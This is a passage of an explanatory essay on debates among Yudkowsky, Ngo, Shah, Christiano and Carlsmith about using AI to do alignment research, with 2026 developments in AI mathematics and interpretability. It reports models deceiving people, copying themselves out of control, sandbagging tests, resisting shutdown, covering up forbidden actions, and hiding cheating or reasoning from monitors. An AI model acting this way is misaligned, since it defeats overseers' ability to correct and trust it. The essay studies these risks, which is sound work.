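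Ngo also described an AI scientist that can work on an experiment for hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to have a long memory. Yudkowsky called such limits an obvious tactic, but not enough to make the problem safe. He recalled a language model that was trained on roughly 380 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time and then handled about 4,000. Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99 percent of its time on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky said that an AI that designs nanosystems and spends 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

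Ngo's case was weakest on the alignment research itself. He acknowledged that he hadn't been very specific about it, and Yudkowsky kept asking what anyone would do with an AI once they had weakened it. But even without a detailed proposal, Ngo had a reason to distrust the general argument about planning. At the next session, he and Yudkowsky discussed Yudkowsky's older focus on AI that becomes powerful by improving itself. Developers had since obtained powerful abilities in a more mundane way, with large neural networks and lots of computing power. Ngo thought another such surprise could make the argument about planning less relevant too.

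Yudkowsky agreed that there might be another surprise, but objected to expecting one with a particular benefit. When Ngo asked how likely it was that one of his miracles would save humanity, he said only that it was less than 10 percent. Much of his pessimism about this came from how unprepared people were to take advantage of a miracle.

### The emails about "nonwet water"

Rohin Shah wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research. On 6 November 2021 he emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate. Yudkowsky asked him not to call the argument his "main" one, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions.

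According to the draft, Yudkowsky considered it plausible but unlikely that AI with little planning ability, relying on long lists of shallow rules of thumb, could do alignment research better than people. He replied that it was not plausible at all. He wrote that AI that does better alignment research is dangerous because the work is so powerful, not because of how the AI does it. He added that asking for a safely weak system that could do a task strong enough to save the world was nearly always asking for "nonwet water", and that alignment research was an extreme case.

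On 8 November Shah offered a corrected version, which said that AI able to help with alignment research enough to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous. He explained that he had written "plausible" because Yudkowsky had called Ngo's idea "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". But Shah had inserted his own description of the idea into that quotation. Yudkowsky's original remark, on 8 September, was about an AI that designs nanosystems from a huge stock of shallow patterns and never learns enough to grasp that people are involved. Yudkowsky didn't expect even that to happen. He had never said the same of an AI that does alignment research, so the email did not contradict him.

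Ngo objected to a different part of the draft. He had meant any system that falls short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, not only narrow AI. He pointed out that having general intelligence does not make people capable of destroying the world.

Shah wrote that he wished the debate had focused more on whether narrow AI could do better alignment research, because this seemed to be a major crux. He expected AI's rules of thumb to get gradually less shallow until they produced what Yudkowsky calls consequentialist plans, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If the change is gradual, AI could for a time plan well enough to help a lot but not well enough to take over. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he mostly expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that would destroy the world if somebody turned it up.

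### Raising the level at which disaster begins

Shah agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, and that this is a major reason for fear. He was more optimistic partly because a precaution that doesn't solve the problem can still raise the level of intelligence at which the problem leads to extinction. For example, if an AI states plans but does not carry them out, a plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people following it don't realise where it leads. Shah thought there was a fair chance that precautions like this would prevent extinction until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act.

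His reply can be written as an inequality. Let D be the level of capability at which AI would cause a catastrophe if nobody took precautions, and U the level at which it could help enough with alignment to make the difference. Yudkowsky thinks D is lower than U. Precautions raise D by some amount d. They may also make the AI less useful, which raises U by some amount u. AI help then comes before disaster if

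U + u < D + d

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 80 and U is 100. Precautions that raise D by 30 and U by 5 leave a narrow safe range, from 105 to 110. Precautions that raise both by 30 leave researchers no better off. Yudkowsky replied to Shah's example, in effect, that d comes with an equally large u. He wrote that if people can save the world by following the AI's plans, having them carry out the plans instead of the AI is no significant improvement. If the plans are too weak to do that, he argued, the AI is "strategically isomorphic to a rock".

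This answer works better against some precautions than others. Limiting an AI's memory makes it less useful for research, but denying it access to the controls of its own computers may barely affect its usefulness. Treating capability as a single number also ignores Ngo's point that an AI may be far more advanced in understanding than in pursuing aims.

Christiano made a related claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), writing that Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how useful AI would become, "including for tasks like AI alignment, before it is catastrophically dangerous". He expected early powerful AI to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large collaborative projects that would at first include many people. No single system would have to learn to plan a whole project by training on projects of that size.

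He also thought natural selection was a weak analogy for training, and animal breeding a closer one, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. If people had been bred to be friendly and to accept correction, he thought they would probably stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. He guessed that with careful breeders, the process would break down only very far beyond current human abilities. This responds to Yudkowsky's view that training gives developers something other than what they trained for. It does less to answer the red-car comparison, because making a driver friendly doesn't remove their ability to drive a blue car.

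Christiano conceded that early help from AI doesn't make the problem go away, and asked why anyone should think AIs will solve alignment if people don't. He was arguing that AI would be useful at some level below D, the level at which it becomes dangerous. That could be true even if U, the level at which its help is enough, is higher than D.

### What the mathematics of 2026 tests

In the first conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said his view ruled out very little. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. He said people might then survive by building a "shallow mind" that memorised huge numbers of proof patterns and searched very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people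 do, though he wasn't sure this would work. But he denied that helping to solve alignment "bears any significant overlap" with such a task.

He and Ngo came up with three differences between proving theorems and doing science. A computer can check a formal proof, while people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world. Finally, designing an experiment means searching for a set-up that will have particular effects, which is already a form of consequentialist planning.

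AI has since proved theorems harder than the one he had in mind, which he described as "only mildly far out of human reach". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had built it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct a day later. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported Alpöge's announcement on 7 December that he, a colleague and Claude had also proved the abc conjecture. By the next day he had released statements of the results but not yet the proofs.

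As Yudkowsky had allowed, AI can now do mathematics beyond what people had managed, and no catastrophe has followed. But Claude is a general model that also writes software and holds conversations, whereas he had imagined a specialised prover. The combination of so many abilities in one system fits the red-car comparison quite well, and the absence of a disaster fits Ngo's view that there is a lot of room below the dangerous level. Yudkowsky could answer that mathematics is a poor test, because he had said that an AI trained to prove theorems would plausibly be slower than most to generalise to taking over the world.

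The results also leave it unclear how deeply Claude understands the mathematics. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Broad search without much understanding might conceivably turn up a counterexample. For the work on the abc conjecture, though, Alpöge wrote that the key was to find "the right definition". Finding a definition that opens up a whole family of problems looks more like the deep abstraction that Yudkowsky thought a shallow prover could do without. But people and Claude did that work together, so the idea may not have been Claude's.

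Another of Claude's proofs, the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, has more to do with planning. Andrew Wiles first proved the theorem in 1995. Anthropic had Claude write the computer-checked proof, and Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days. Anthropic says its staff gave encouragement but no mathematics apart from a one-line statement of the goal. A team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's and proved them. This is close to Christiano's picture of large projects built up from smaller tasks. It also means that people can no longer count on AI losing track of its work after a few days, as Ngo's imagined scientist did. Ngo had expected that limit only in systems that weren't trained for long tasks, and companies want AI that can finish them.

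None of these theorems required Claude to form hypotheses about the physical world or run an experiment on another AI. Programming is closer to alignment research, and Yudkowsky had ranked writing AI code as more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. AI now writes a lot of this code, which probably explains most of the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic. This has not caused the disaster that his ranking might suggest, but he was talking about code from a system able to solve alignment, and today's systems have not solved it.

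### Deception and power-seeking in current models

Current models' behavior is less encouraging for Ngo. In an essay on AI motivations, Carlsmith notes that models have been willing to deceive people, copy themselves out of their developers' control, deliberately do badly on tests and resist shutdown. He thinks they mostly did so for reasons that people can follow, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or completing a task. Sometimes they had shifted into a different persona, and some of the results might reflect a drive for power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, but he warned that this could change fast.

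Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on an AI having strange goals, though it is some comfort that these are familiar. An AI that resists shutdown to finish its task is doing, on a small scale, what he would predict of any capable planner. The findings also count against one of Ngo's hopes. He had thought it plausible that an AI could solve scientific problems while hardly knowing that it was an AI or that people were training it. An AI that deliberately fails a test, or tries to stop people from shutting it down, must have some grasp of its own situation.

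But the same generation of models does a great deal of useful work. An AI can have dangerous tendencies before it is capable of catastrophic harm, and Shah and Christiano want to use AIs in that range. Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often count bad incidents as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier. That complaint seems fair, but good behaviour from an AI too weak to take over is only weak evidence of how one able to do so would behave.

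### Whether AIs with imperfect motives can still do useful work

Carlsmith wrote the essay partly in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He was about to start a job at Anthropic and spoke only for himself. He thinks it quite plausible that AIs built with current methods will continue to have strange motives, and one model's recorded reasoning struck him as the work of a "strange, alien mind". But he doubts that this makes catastrophe nearly certain.

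Carlsmith grants that if an AI is going to reshape the future to suit its own long-term goals, those goals have to be almost exactly right, and that current methods can't achieve this. But he argues that researchers only need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power to help them with alignment. He compares this to a person who refuses to lie, who considers whether their own action would be a lie rather than how to minimise the number of lies in the world. He thinks a motive of this kind can be somewhat wrong and still keep an AI safe.

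In his example, one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that also led to honest behaviour in training. The two concepts differ in some cases, but those cases may not matter. He makes the same point about programs that recognise cats in photographs. These programs can make mistakes no person would make and still classify new pictures reliably enough to be useful.

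Ngo made a less developed version of this suggestion in 2021, when he said an AI's rough goal could as plausibly be obedience as paperclips. Yudkowsky objected that training would produce a goal that merely coincided with obedience during training. Carlsmith answers that such a goal may be good enough, as long as it also coincides with obedience in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

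Carlsmith also denies that a little ambition is enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. The AI's choice depends not only on how much it wants power, but also on how satisfied it is with what it can get by permitted means, how averse it is to the steps a takeover would involve, and how much it minds failing. If it could take over with almost no effort or risk, even a slight wish for power might be enough to make it try. He thinks the AIs that would help with alignment research will be in a much weaker position, especially if developers restrict what they can do. Some could also have only short-term goals, which give an AI less reason to gather power.

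He acknowledges several problems with this plan. People will want some AIs to pursue results over years, and an AI that may not lie can look for a way to gain power without lying. An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it when enough is at stake, but one that treats the rule as absolute may become too cautious to be useful. The comparison with recognising cats also leaves out AIs that behave well in training to mislead their trainers. That is a large exception, because models have already deceived people and deliberately failed tests.

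Carlsmith's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore narrower than it may seem. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives, although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work. If people end up relying on such AIs in this way, he wants them to use the early ones to end that reliance as quickly as possible.

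## Whether people could check an AI's alignment research

Even an AI that never tries to take power can make mistakes about alignment, and its help is worth little unless people notice them. In the September 2021 chat, one of Yudkowsky's guests suggested scalable oversight as a remedy, with AI helpers doing only well-specified tasks whose results people could already check. The guest was responding to Yudkowsky's claim that people can't tell by inspection whether a DNA sequence is safe.

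In MIRI's published log, Yudkowsky answered that he had never seen a plausible story, for any particular design, of how thoughts that people can oversee "compound into very powerful human-non-overseeable outputs that are trustworthy". People start with Python code and a great many numbers, and they need to end up with a nanosystem design they can trust. He didn't think that giving the checkers AI support explained how to get from one to the other.

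The guest replied that nobody would have to check the design directly. People could check an argument or a proof that it was safe, even if they could never have come up with the design or the argument themselves. Yudkowsky said that if an untrustworthy superintelligence wrote the explanations, he would expect it to convince people of things that weren't true and to "covertly directly hack the humans" in ways he wouldn't understand even after being told what had happened. He said anyone who dared to read its arguments would first need a reason to think it was aligned, and asked where that reason would come from.

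The guest had not meant to start with a superintelligence, and went back to the slow, checkable approach that Yudkowsky dismissed because he thought there was too little time for it. They therefore never settled what happens when the AI is about as clever as a good researcher, the case most plans for AI-assisted alignment depend on.

### Consequences, persuasion and imitation

Yudkowsky objected that people can't trace the consequences of a complicated output, that a capable system can persuade its checkers of falsehoods, and that training a fast model to imitate a slow, trusted process introduces errors. An answer to one of these objections may not address the other two.

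Yudkowsky developed the point about consequences in MIRI's edited copy of his June 2022 list. He argues that an AI smarter than people in some field considers options they never think of (entry 28), and that its outputs take effect in a world nobody fully understands (entry 29). If people could not have made a plan themselves, the plan must rely on something they don't know (entry 30). He compares this to showing a correct air conditioner design to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study it and still not see why the air comes out cold. He concludes that no AGI output is both strong enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before acting on it.

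He was writing about plans that somebody carries out. A research result has no effect until people act on it, and they can often test it on a small model first. But they want an alignment method to work on systems more capable than any they have tested it on, and its effects on those systems may be as hard to foresee as the effects of a plan.

An AI can be persuasive without intending to be. In entry 20, Yudkowsky observes that people who rate an AI's answers make regular, predictable errors, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings learns the errors too. For instance, if the raters are too easily impressed by confident writing, training will reward confidence. Entry 31 describes a worse problem, in which an AI understands its situation and chooses its outputs to mislead people, including about how much it understands. An AI at the level of a good researcher could easily have the first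 problem, but it would have the second only if it also had a reason to deceive.

A second AI might do the checking. In entry 35 Yudkowsky argues that two sufficiently intelligent AIs could strike a deal. The AI that designs a nanosystem might commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. He excludes human-level AIs from this scenario because the checker must be able to verify the commitment. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that realistic proposals don't rely on what the checker wants. Under these proposals, developers keep training until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to the other AI's proposals. He also expected early AIs to be too messy to reason about one another's code.

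The objection to imitation applies to iterated amplification, in which developers repeatedly train a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower group. Yudkowsky said that the fast model would reproduce some answers unfaithfully because gradient descent is imperfect. Such errors can arise without deceit or superintelligence. If, hypothetically, each round of training spoiled 1 percent of the answers and nobody corrected them, nearly 10 percent would be wrong after ten rounds. Whether errors accumulate this way depends on how many the group catches when it combines answers. A researcher who reads what an AI has written doesn't face this problem.

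### Using AI to see inside AI

If people can't judge what an AI produces, they might instead find out what it was thinking. This idea came up in Shah and Yudkowsky's conversation on 6 November 2021, when Yudkowsky asked what a safely narrow AI that helps with alignment research could look like "concretely".

He suspected that optimists stay vague to avoid choosing between a powerful AI and a safe one. They would picture their AI handing over recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Shah disagreed that this described him and gave examples. One AI assistant could study a network's weights, run experiments and label the parts in ways people understand, such as with a short phrase, a picture or a paragraph. Another could work out how the parts fit together and rewrite the network as readable Python. A third could search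 for inputs that make the network do something people would rate as bad. Developers could then train on those inputs or hold them back to test their other methods.

Yudkowsky said these were more ways of getting human-language translations of "giant inscrutable matrices". He had many similar ideas and estimated that if he could test 60 of them, about 5 percent, or three, might work. He still expected everyone to die, because better tools would give people "stronger evidence that our systems are planning to kill us" but no way to build a system that wasn't. Shah pointed out that training on the bad inputs does change the system. Yudkowsky answers this in entry 27 of the June 2022 list, where he writes that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

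Yudkowsky and Shah did agree that "AIs helping us with alignment" can mean very different things. It can mean brilliant AIs that hand people a textbook from the future, which Yudkowsky considered powerful but lethal, or help with literature reviews, which he considered safe but useless. He said that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending $50 million on having humans write them. Shah meant a third kind of help, the tools for looking inside networks, and he found it revealing that this turned out not to be the crux. The two men mostly disagreed about how hard it is to align a large, opaque network.

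In this conversation Yudkowsky allowed that the tools might expose a plot, but said people would then have no remedy, so he wasn't really objecting that people can't check. This is the argument about time again, since a rival could still destroy the world after one company had seen the danger and stopped. The evidence would be very useful if it convinced governments to stop the rival too.

### Christiano on verification and generation

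Christiano thought Yudkowsky was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" to say that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to alignment research. He argued that practical experience in almost any field of research and development shows that checking work (verification) is much easier than producing it (generation). Jan Leike later used the same argument to defend OpenAI's plan.

In arithmetic, for example, a person might have to try 24 primes in turn to find the two whose product is 8,633, but can check the answer, 89 and 97, with one multiplication. The gap in effort gets much wider as the numbers grow, and the check works just as well if the answer comes from someone who wants to cheat.

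Yudkowsky expected any AI capable of a pivotal act to be so good at manipulating people that having AIs debate one another would be pointless. Christiano replied that AIs with a human-like mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and persuasion around the same time, and that either could come first. But he argued that developers who want research will train AIs mainly for research and give them tools for it. Many AIs will also work on it together, while an AI trying to win a debate often has to manipulate the judge alone. He added that people are poorly adapted to research because it is far from anything their ancestors did, so he "very weakly" expected AI to have a comparative advantage in research.

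If Christiano is right, there could be a period when AI already does very good research but people can still resist its arguments. However, developers also train AIs on people's ratings, and this weakens his point about training because it is a kind of practice in pleasing the people who check their work. He stated most of his claims without much argument, and he added that easy verification wasn't part of his central hopes for alignment.

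A footnote to the same post shows why Christiano might not want to rely on it. It lists difficulties from an earlier report by his research centre. One is that an AI could tamper with its sensors in ways so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognise the tampering even if they studied the plan for a very long time. Another is that most known ways of training an AI to answer questions beyond human ability seem to work only for questions people could answer if they had a lot more computing power. Christiano thinks that this won't always be enough.

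### Proofs, scores and arguments

Only some parts of alignment research resemble the factoring example. A single paper could contain a machine-checked proof, a benchmark score and an argument about future systems, and a reader would have to check each in a different way.

Omohundro made the case for proofs in the 2021 chat. He pointed out that a 500-line program can rapidly check the 38,000 theorems in Metamath. Nobody has to trust the author of such a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's community certified in November 2026 is far too long for anyone to read, but a computer could check every step.

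People still have to check that the theorem is the one they want. That is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which has had a precise statement since 1859. Yudkowsky asked Omohundro what theorem anyone would prove about a safe AI. Omohundro gave the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. Engineers would formally describe the robot's position, the boundary of the property, the hardware and the program. Yudkowsky answered that a trained network's picture of the world comes without labels and matches neither human concepts nor reality exactly. There is therefore "a great type-gap" between what people can prove about the network and what they want to be true, and even a perfect check on the proof does not narrow it.

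A benchmark score may not measure what people hope it measures. Carlsmith, in his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, calls work judged by such scores "number go up". Suppose an AI proposes a training method and reports that it cuts the rate at which a model cheats on programming tests from 8 percent to 1 percent. Anyone with the model can rerun the test and confirm the figure, but that won't show whether the model cheats less or has learned to cheat in ways the test misses.

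Carlsmith cites experimental evidence for the less welcome possibility. In work from 2025, Baker and colleagues trained a model against the bad intentions that appeared in its written reasoning, which hid the cheating without removing it. A researcher who counted only openly stated bad intentions would have reported success, so the result also supports what Yudkowsky wrote about detectors in entry 27.

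Arguments about systems that don't exist yet are the hardest to check. One example is the argument that an AI trained in a certain way will still accept correction once it is much cleverer than its makers. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research, which he defines by how people evaluate it. They can only think about the argument and debate it, and they never get to see the answer before they have to rely on it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where thoughtful people have disagreed for a very long time.

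Alignment researchers disagree about one another's work, even after years in the field. Yudkowsky wrote in his June 2022 list that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress", while Christiano thought Yudkowsky hadn't engaged with the strongest proposals. This disagreement complicates training an AI to do alignment research at the level of the best human experts because, as Carlsmith points out, somebody has to decide who those experts are.

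He puts a lot of alignment research in a middle category he calls normal science, along with most of biology and physics. Examples include an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways, and tests of whether auditors can detect an objective hidden in a model. Interpreting these results takes judgment, but other researchers can repeat the experiment or try a new one, and they can do so quickly because the work runs on computers. Topics also move into this category, as deceptive AI did when models became capable enough for people to study it in experiments as well as in theory.

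AI companies face some of the same difficulties. An assistant that flatters its users or cheats on its tests is also bad at improving AI, so companies have commercial reasons to solve these problems, and alignment researchers could borrow the solutions. But a commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, and can try again when a project fails. For alignment, they have only fallible human judgment and may not get another try. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate. In that case, AI would speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, when anyone trying to solve alignment within Yudkowsky's window needs the reverse.

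### How much an imperfect check achieves

Suppose a helper submits 100 research results, of which 10 are flawed. A checker catches 80 percent of the flawed results and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the sound ones. On average the checker lets through 2 flawed results and 85.5 sound ones. The flawed share of the accepted work is then

2 / (2 + 85.5) = 2.3 percent

compared with 10 percent before. In general, if a share f of the results is flawed, and the checker catches a share c of the flawed results and wrongly rejects a share r of the sound ones, the flawed share of the accepted work is

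f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]

This assumes that the helper makes honest mistakes, which don't depend on what the checker is good at spotting. If the flaws tend to get past this checker, the 80 percent figure no longer applies. With a catch rate of 10 percent, 9 flawed results get through and make up 9.5 percent of the accepted work. If the checker catches none, the share is 10.5 percent, slightly worse than with no check, because the checker still rejects some sound work. Checking improves the mix only when c is larger than r.

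Yudkowsky's question about how checkable pieces add up also matters here, because an argument that a system is safe may rest on many results. The last column of this table gives the chance that 20 accepted results are all sound, if flaws occur independently.

| Check | Flawed results accepted | Sound results accepted | Flawed share | Chance that 20 are all sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% | 12% |
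| One checker, honest mistakes | 2 | 85.5 | 2.3% | 63% |
| Two independent checkers, both must accept | 0.4 | 81.2 | 0.5% | 91% |
| One checker, flaws that mostly pass | 9 | 85.5 | 9.5% | 14% |
| One checker, flaws that always pass | 10 | 85.5 | 10.5% | 11% |

A second checker helps a great deal if it misses different things from the first, but adds little if both miss the same things, as copies of the same model or two people with the same training may. The systematic errors in entry 20 therefore matter more than the number of checkers.

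An AI helper can produce flawed work that passes review even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. If developers reward it for accepted results, training discourages only the flaws that the checker catches. The helper may respond by making fewer mistakes, or by making just as many in places where the checker doesn't look. The checker's records show the same decline in rejections either way.

### Experiments with known answers

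Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which results are flawed. Carlsmith suggests several experiments that meet this condition. In one, two AIs argue before a judge who doesn't initially know the answer to a question. One AI argues for the true answer and the other for a false one, and the experimenters count how often the judge chooses the true one. In another, developers keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help. Experimenters could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find them.

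He is unsure how far such methods will go. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if they split the job into small parts and listened to AIs debate it. Human physicists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman string theory. But he thinks it should be substantially easier to check work at the level of the best human researchers, and he asks only that the first automated researchers reach that level.

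Success in these experiments would still have to carry over to questions without known answers. Carlsmith also proposes testing whether it does. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train an AI on the first level and see how well it does on the second. The result gives them some evidence about how it would do on the third, as long as the AI isn't deliberately behaving well only where people can check its work.

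AI agents already do some alignment research, mostly the parts that people can check. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. Anthropic has built agents that design evaluations, attack new models to find weaknesses and carry out more open-ended investigations of them, though the agents have many limitations. On a four-level scale by the researchers Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, all of this work is at the lowest level, where people write the overall procedure and AI partly automates the tasks in it. This work is useful and fairly close to what Shah described in 2021, but it is little evidence of whether people could check an AI that chose the research questions itself.

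### What interpretability tools can show

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, would make much of this easier. Carlsmith notes that if people could see that an AI was honestly trying its best, they would have good reason to trust work they couldn't evaluate themselves. Yudkowsky didn't expect interpretability to get that far in time. He complained in entry 25 that pictures of what a network is attending to don't answer the question "was it planning how to kill us or not?" Christiano agreed that the problem looked hard, but called him unreasonably pessimistic about the field and mostly ignorant of its state at the time.

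On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team published *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). According to the update, the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into components that people can interpret. This had proved difficult, and over the previous year the team had moved towards work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

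Anthropic's researchers have had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. They use such tools to monitor the company's models in production and to investigate incidents, including some in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. But the researchers do not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anyone checking an AI's alignment research could therefore use them to look for signs of trouble, but finding none would not be enough reason to accept the research.

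Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has made the same distinction. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

The need for these tools is growing because an easier method, in which people or other AIs read the reasoning that many models write before answering, may be getting less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in its *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's update, that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade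 as AI develops.

This evidence supports both sides of the 2021 conversation in part. Tools that turn a network's activity into readable text are close to the first assistant Shah imagined. Yudkowsky was right that full understanding would not come quickly, and five years later researchers still can't look inside the most capable models and confirm that they are safe. His stronger claim, that evidence of a plot would be useless, has not been properly tested, but Anthropic's investigations at least give its staff a chance to find out what went wrong before a more capable model does the same thing.

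### Where checking becomes hard

Alignment tasks range from easy to hard depending on how precisely people can say what they want. The easier tasks include watching another AI for cheating and designing a better debate procedure to meet criteria that people have written down. The difficulty rises sharply once the AI helps decide what counts as success. This can happen with a goal such as making AIs more honest, because people recognise some progress when they see it but can't define it precisely, and the AI may need to change the criteria along the way. At the hard end, people ask AIs to make sure that future AIs are aligned, and check only a little of the work.

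At that point Carlsmith would look more closely at where the work came from. He compares this to a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to invent such a good one. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Researchers rely on this kind of evidence about colleagues all the time because they can usually assume a colleague is trying to get things right, but they have less reason to assume this about an AI.

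People have the least reason to trust their checks if the AI may be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code. A review that catches ordinary bugs may miss the ones an employee has hidden on purpose, and scientists have rarely had to check their colleagues' work for deliberate sabotage. A scheming AI could also hold back good ideas, and people couldn't discover this by inspecting the work it hands in. Carlsmith would consider using such an AI only temporarily, for research that people can check very thoroughly, and mainly to find out how to stop AIs from scheming. He calls even this quite scary. He thinks current models are probably not schemers, and that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research might not be either.

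He proposes leaving most of the conceptual research until later. Developers would first automate experimental work, which can be checked more reliably, and do a great deal of it to improve debate, interpretability and the other methods of checking. They would then use those methods to try to automate the conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that they can build a safe automated researcher without major new conceptual advances, just as people may not need new physics to build an AI that does physics.

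Before they rely on that researcher, however, someone has to combine many experimental results into a judgment that it is safe, and Carlsmith acknowledges that this is partly conceptual work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that plans of this kind could fail at this step even if no AI is scheming. The plan it examines also starts with agents that write code, run experiments and design evaluations, after developers have confirmed that the agents aren't scheming. But alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. The agents could therefore produce a compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessment, and developers who believed it would accidentally deploy a misaligned AI.

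## The April 2022 post and its rule for acting under long odds

Yudkowsky's objections to using AI to solve alignment were part of a wider judgment that no existing alignment plan would work. He published that judgment, with advice for people who shared it, in a LessWrong post on 1 April 2022 titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". Since he considered survival unattainable, he suggested that people try to help humanity die "with slightly more dignity".

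He began with his own organisation, MIRI, which he said hadn't solved alignment "and at least knows that it didn't". He gave Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. The best known of those schemes was iterated amplification, so this is the closest he came in the post to a verdict on AI-assisted alignment, though he didn't argue for that verdict there.

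He thought Olah's interpretability work would at best let somebody at DeepMind give a speculative warning that a system in training might be starting to plan to deceive its operators. As he had already told Shah, nobody would know how to fix the problem. The managers would carry on, because the warning was uncertain, rivals were close behind, and nothing would help anyway if the gloomiest people were right. The warning signal would vanish soon afterwards.

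Yudkowsky still thought Olah's work was worth doing. Without Olah, probably nobody would try to read a system's intentions, and Yudkowsky considered it more dignified for humanity to die after someone had given a warning. He felt the same about MIRI's failed research, because somebody had to find out whether a serious attempt would be enough. He thought it would be more dignified still if DeepMind and Anthropic understood the danger and held back, even if Facebook's AI lab then destroyed the world a year or so later.

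### How much of the post was a joke

Most of the post is questions and answers. In the sixth question, a reader points out the date and asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, then calls the post a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever got that desperate. He tells the reader to decide which world to live in by working out what is true. The answer gives people who might panic the easy way to retreat that he had just written they should have.

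A commenter objected that the answer was a lie if Yudkowsky believed the rest of the post. He replied that lies are meant to deceive, and that saying something everyone knows is false isn't lying. But some readers in the same discussion couldn't tell what he believed.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed that only the post's title and its answer to the sixth question were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. The post's "0%" chance of survival was loose language. Bensinger later said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's real figure were as low as one in a billion. The LessWrong user landfish, who replied to the post in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, had also heard Yudkowsky say "basically all those things" on other days of the year.

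Bensinger then went through what readers might think the title meant for MIRI. He confirmed that the largest group among its research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low and would act accordingly. He didn't consider this a big change. In 2014, before Soares ran MIRI, the Financial Times reported that Soares saw a 5 percent chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful for a time after the spirit of cooperation at a conference in Puerto Rico impressed him, but later changed his mind again.

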